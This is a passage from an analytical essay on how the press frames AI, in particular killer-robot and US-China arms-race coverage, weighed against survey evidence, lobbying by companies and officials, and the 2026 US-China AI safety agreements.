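Piper and Pearman attribute much of this to a gloomier press in general. In a comparison group of 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI, those from North America were negative even more often, at 41 percent. After they adjusted for tone, North America's lead in cautionary lessons shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. A weakness of the comparison is that both versions of the tone question they print are about how the story represents AI, which is an odd question for an article that barely mentions it.

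They compared regions, not years, so their results can't show whether American coverage became more negative after 2020. But the results do make it hard to argue that opportunity frames had replaced threat frames in the American press by 2024.

### Killer robots after 2020

Imbrie and colleagues suggest that early concerns about military AI may have become less salient "for now". But the search found 96 uses of the Killer Robots frame in 2020, double the average of 48 a year for 2012 to 2019. Its share fell by about two-thirds because other AI coverage grew much faster.

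The counts don't measure whether people stopped worrying. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to an automatic defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

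The automatic system got the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain. The question described a defensive weapon, and one built to attack would probably have been rated lower. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to accept this system. For all six uses combined, that objection made almost no difference, and people's general belief in the benefits of AI mattered most. This suggests that the Killer Robots frame matches a real but narrow unease. A single survey can't show whether that unease has grown or shrunk since 2015.

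On 21 November 2026, members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum where *Slaughterbots* premiered, agreed to spend two more years developing rules for autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International. The agreement leaves that question open. The Associated Press was more pessimistic, reporting in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that efforts to set firm rules had stalled.

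Both headlines contain the phrase "killer robots", eleven years after the frame peaked. CSET's search would have counted the Associated Press story but missed the Reuters story, which never mentions AI.

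## What the findings mean for the arms-race narrative

*Contending Frames* warns about arms-race talk, but its Competition frame also covers business rivalry, so the frame's count does not measure arms-race stories alone. Separating rivalry between states from rivalry between companies, as Imbrie and colleagues suggest for future studies, could change the ranking. If more than 391 of the 728 Competition articles from 2020 (about 54 percent) were only about companies, rivalry between states would be less common than the Economic Gold Rush frame, which was used 337 times.

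Nguyen and Hekman came closer to isolating the national rivalry. They studied 3,055 texts from *The Washington Post*, which CSET's database lacked, and the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. They read some of the texts themselves and used software that recognises names, such as those of countries and companies. Both newspapers described similar potential in AI, but *The Washington Post* was more critical of it, while the Hong Kong paper presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. They also differed clearly in how they portrayed risks and conflicts, so their readers may be getting different accounts of the same competition.

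The choice of search words can matter even more than the choice of newspaper. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for a competition frame centred on the danger of losing to China. Schiff's word list matched 3,957 of the 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned AI from 2017 to 2019, or 69 percent. CSET's search matched 105 in nine years, about 3 percent of the roughly 3,800 *Times* articles in its collection. Schiff counted any article that contained even one keyword, as a long article easily can. The true share of arms-race stories is probably far from both figures.

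The warning also depends on three claims that the frame counts can't test: that coverage shapes public opinion, that public opinion shapes what leaders do, and that leaders who believe they are in a race cooperate less on safety, testing and standards. CSET stated the second claim most plainly in *Mainframes*: "Public perceptions of AI shape the calculus of national leaders."

### Does race coverage change opinion?

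A good test would randomly assign some people to read about a race and others to read something else. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, came close. They told a sample of Americans that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some respondents then received one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official.
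- The arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for everyone's good.

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

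The articles mostly had little effect. The call to stay ahead of China did not noticeably raise support for military investment, while the Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The Musk result should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and if these are independent, there is about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one looks significant by luck at the usual 5 percent threshold. Second, the Hawking article gave the same warning about war without the same result.

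The experiment can't show the effect of the idea of a race by itself, because the control group also read that a race was beginning. But a warning about the race did make readers less keen on military investment. CSET's count includes both such warnings and calls to win the race, so more articles with the frame could move opinion in either direction.

Respondents also didn't treat competition and cooperation as opposites. On average they weakly agreed with both statements, and the correlation between their answers was only −0.05.

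There is better evidence that people become more hawkish when they think a rival is ahead of them. In a Gallup poll covered by Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinions changed once respondents considered another country building them. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Transformer lists among the groups that apparently shaped the Biden administration's view of the race. *Public Opinion and National Security* (Singer, 2024) used evidence from Britain, Taiwan and Israel to show that people accept higher economic costs when they face an adversary in technology. But these findings concern beliefs about rivals, which people can get from many sources besides articles about AI.

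Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but they differ on how important that is. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults. Forty-three percent thought it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. Among people aged 65 and older, 56 percent thought it extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

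RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) sounds more dramatic. It calls the public's answer to whether AI is a must-win competition "a resounding yes" because 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, but that includes people only slightly above the midpoint. Pew's figure is 77 percent if "somewhat important" answers are also counted, so the two surveys mostly agree.

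RAND also found that people who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND attributes the worry to broader views of China. If so, AI coverage would explain less of it, although someone can be familiar with ChatGPT without having read much about an arms race.

### Do leaders follow the public?

Schiff tested whether members of Congress talked more about AI competition when the public or the press talked more about it. Schiff made week-by-week comparisons of 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and the *Times* articles.

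When public tweeting about AI rose by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary fluctuation, Congress tweeted about AI 22 percent more than its baseline that week. For tweets using the competition frame, the increase was only 3.7 percent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.73). Competition coverage in the *Times* was no better a predictor (p = 0.74). Yet over the three years, the frame's share of Congress's AI tweets grew from almost zero to about a quarter. Schiff suggests that members may have been listening to experts on geopolitics and the military.

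This is weak evidence against public influence, since Congress sent only 187 competition tweets in three years, or about one a week. A real effect could easily go undetected in so small a sample. The measure of *Times* coverage was also crude, because it flagged most of the newspaper's AI articles, and people who tweet about #AI are not typical voters. Schiff cautions against treating any of the relationships as causal.

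Still, recent American policy doesn't much resemble what voters tell pollsters they want. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing regulatory barriers. In April 2026 a majority of voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of creative organisations that campaigns on AI and copyright.

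People can want their country to lead in AI and still support international oversight. Respondents in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* rated American dominance in AI as very important, but preferred that multinational and public-private partnerships manage such systems. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found less enthusiasm for international oversight. Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation.

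### Companies and officials as the source

Perhaps the press gets the arms-race narrative from companies and officials, rather than the other way around. Transformer makes this case in an article based on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Hashim and Snell. They write that American fears of losing an AI race began with China's 2017 development plan, and argue that technology companies soon used those fears to resist regulation.

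In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang's company, Scale AI, had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

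The large share of press releases in CSET's Competition count partly fits this account, but many of those releases may just have boasted about beating another company.

Companies clearly promoted the story, but it is less clear that they persuaded anyone. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but officials who had read China's plan might have wanted the money anyway. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. One official later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

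Policy researchers could influence government more directly. Transformer, citing a report by *WIRED*, says several people who overlapped at CSET and the White House's science office did key work on the 2022 controls on chip exports to China. It names Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. None of them wrote *Contending Frames*, and colleagues at a research centre can disagree. But if the report is right, people from the centre that warned about competitive narratives also helped design one of the main policies of the competition. Transformer has a conflict of interest, because its primary funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded CSET and supports the centre where the article's author works.

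People also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, invokes China to support tighter chip controls, while the chipmaker Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, even brought up China when arguing for faster reviews of broadband permits, according to ArcaMax.

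The most consistent use of the arms-race narrative may be to oppose regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the narrative limits regulatory ambition at home and reduces international efforts to "toothless statements of principle". One of its examples is Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with European-style rules.

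### The case that the race is real

The race narrative can be useful to companies and still be true. The AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance imperative. When a government announces that it is racing and restricts its rival's access to chips, a journalist who calls this a race is describing its policy accurately.

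Many people who use arms-race language also have a substantive argument. Influential people in the Biden administration came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Amodei warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. If they are right, it is more dangerous for newspapers to understate how serious the contest is than to exaggerate it.

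Some of these people stand to profit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. But someone who sincerely believed the forecast might do the same.

Transformer mainly objects that China doesn't seem to be running the same race. The government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that does want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

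This is good evidence against a state-led Chinese sprint to AGI, but not against rivalry more generally. American export controls may hold down Chinese spending on computing. And some American officials don't define winning as reaching AGI first. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". China's emphasis on adoption is much closer to that contest than to a race to AGI.

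The narrative could also become true because people believe it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AI competition does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, but China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. A similar worry motivated CSET's study. Because the narrative could itself help cause a race, later evidence that China was racing wouldn't prove that the early headlines had been right.

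### Race talk and cooperation in 2026

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competition makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. The researchers attribute unsafe choices partly to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and not only to a taste for risk. But these participants were actually competing, so the experiment is weaker evidence about officials who only read that they are in a race.

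The US-China talks of 2026 are a more direct test of the warning as it applies to governments, and they went better than it might suggest. The two countries had held their last official AI dialogue in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Two years later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a new one.

At a three-day summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, speed up work on military crisis communications, and hold an AI dialogue in November. The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought these steps important. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said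 the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CSET's search would not find an article that made this substitution throughout.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier in the year Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard, so an official can evidently use competitive language and still support an agreement with China.

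These agreements rule out the crudest version of CSET's warning, that race talk makes cooperation impossible, but they don't show that such talk is harmless. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding on military AI will work. The United States also tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting. CSET worried mainly about common standards and joint work on testing and safety, which require more trust than a channel for reporting incidents.

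Race language may also do harm that never appears in a summit statement. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

Perhaps the two governments would have reached stronger or earlier agreements without years of such language. But rivalry can also be a reason to talk, since countries that fear each other have more need for a way to manage a crisis. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, during the nuclear arms race.
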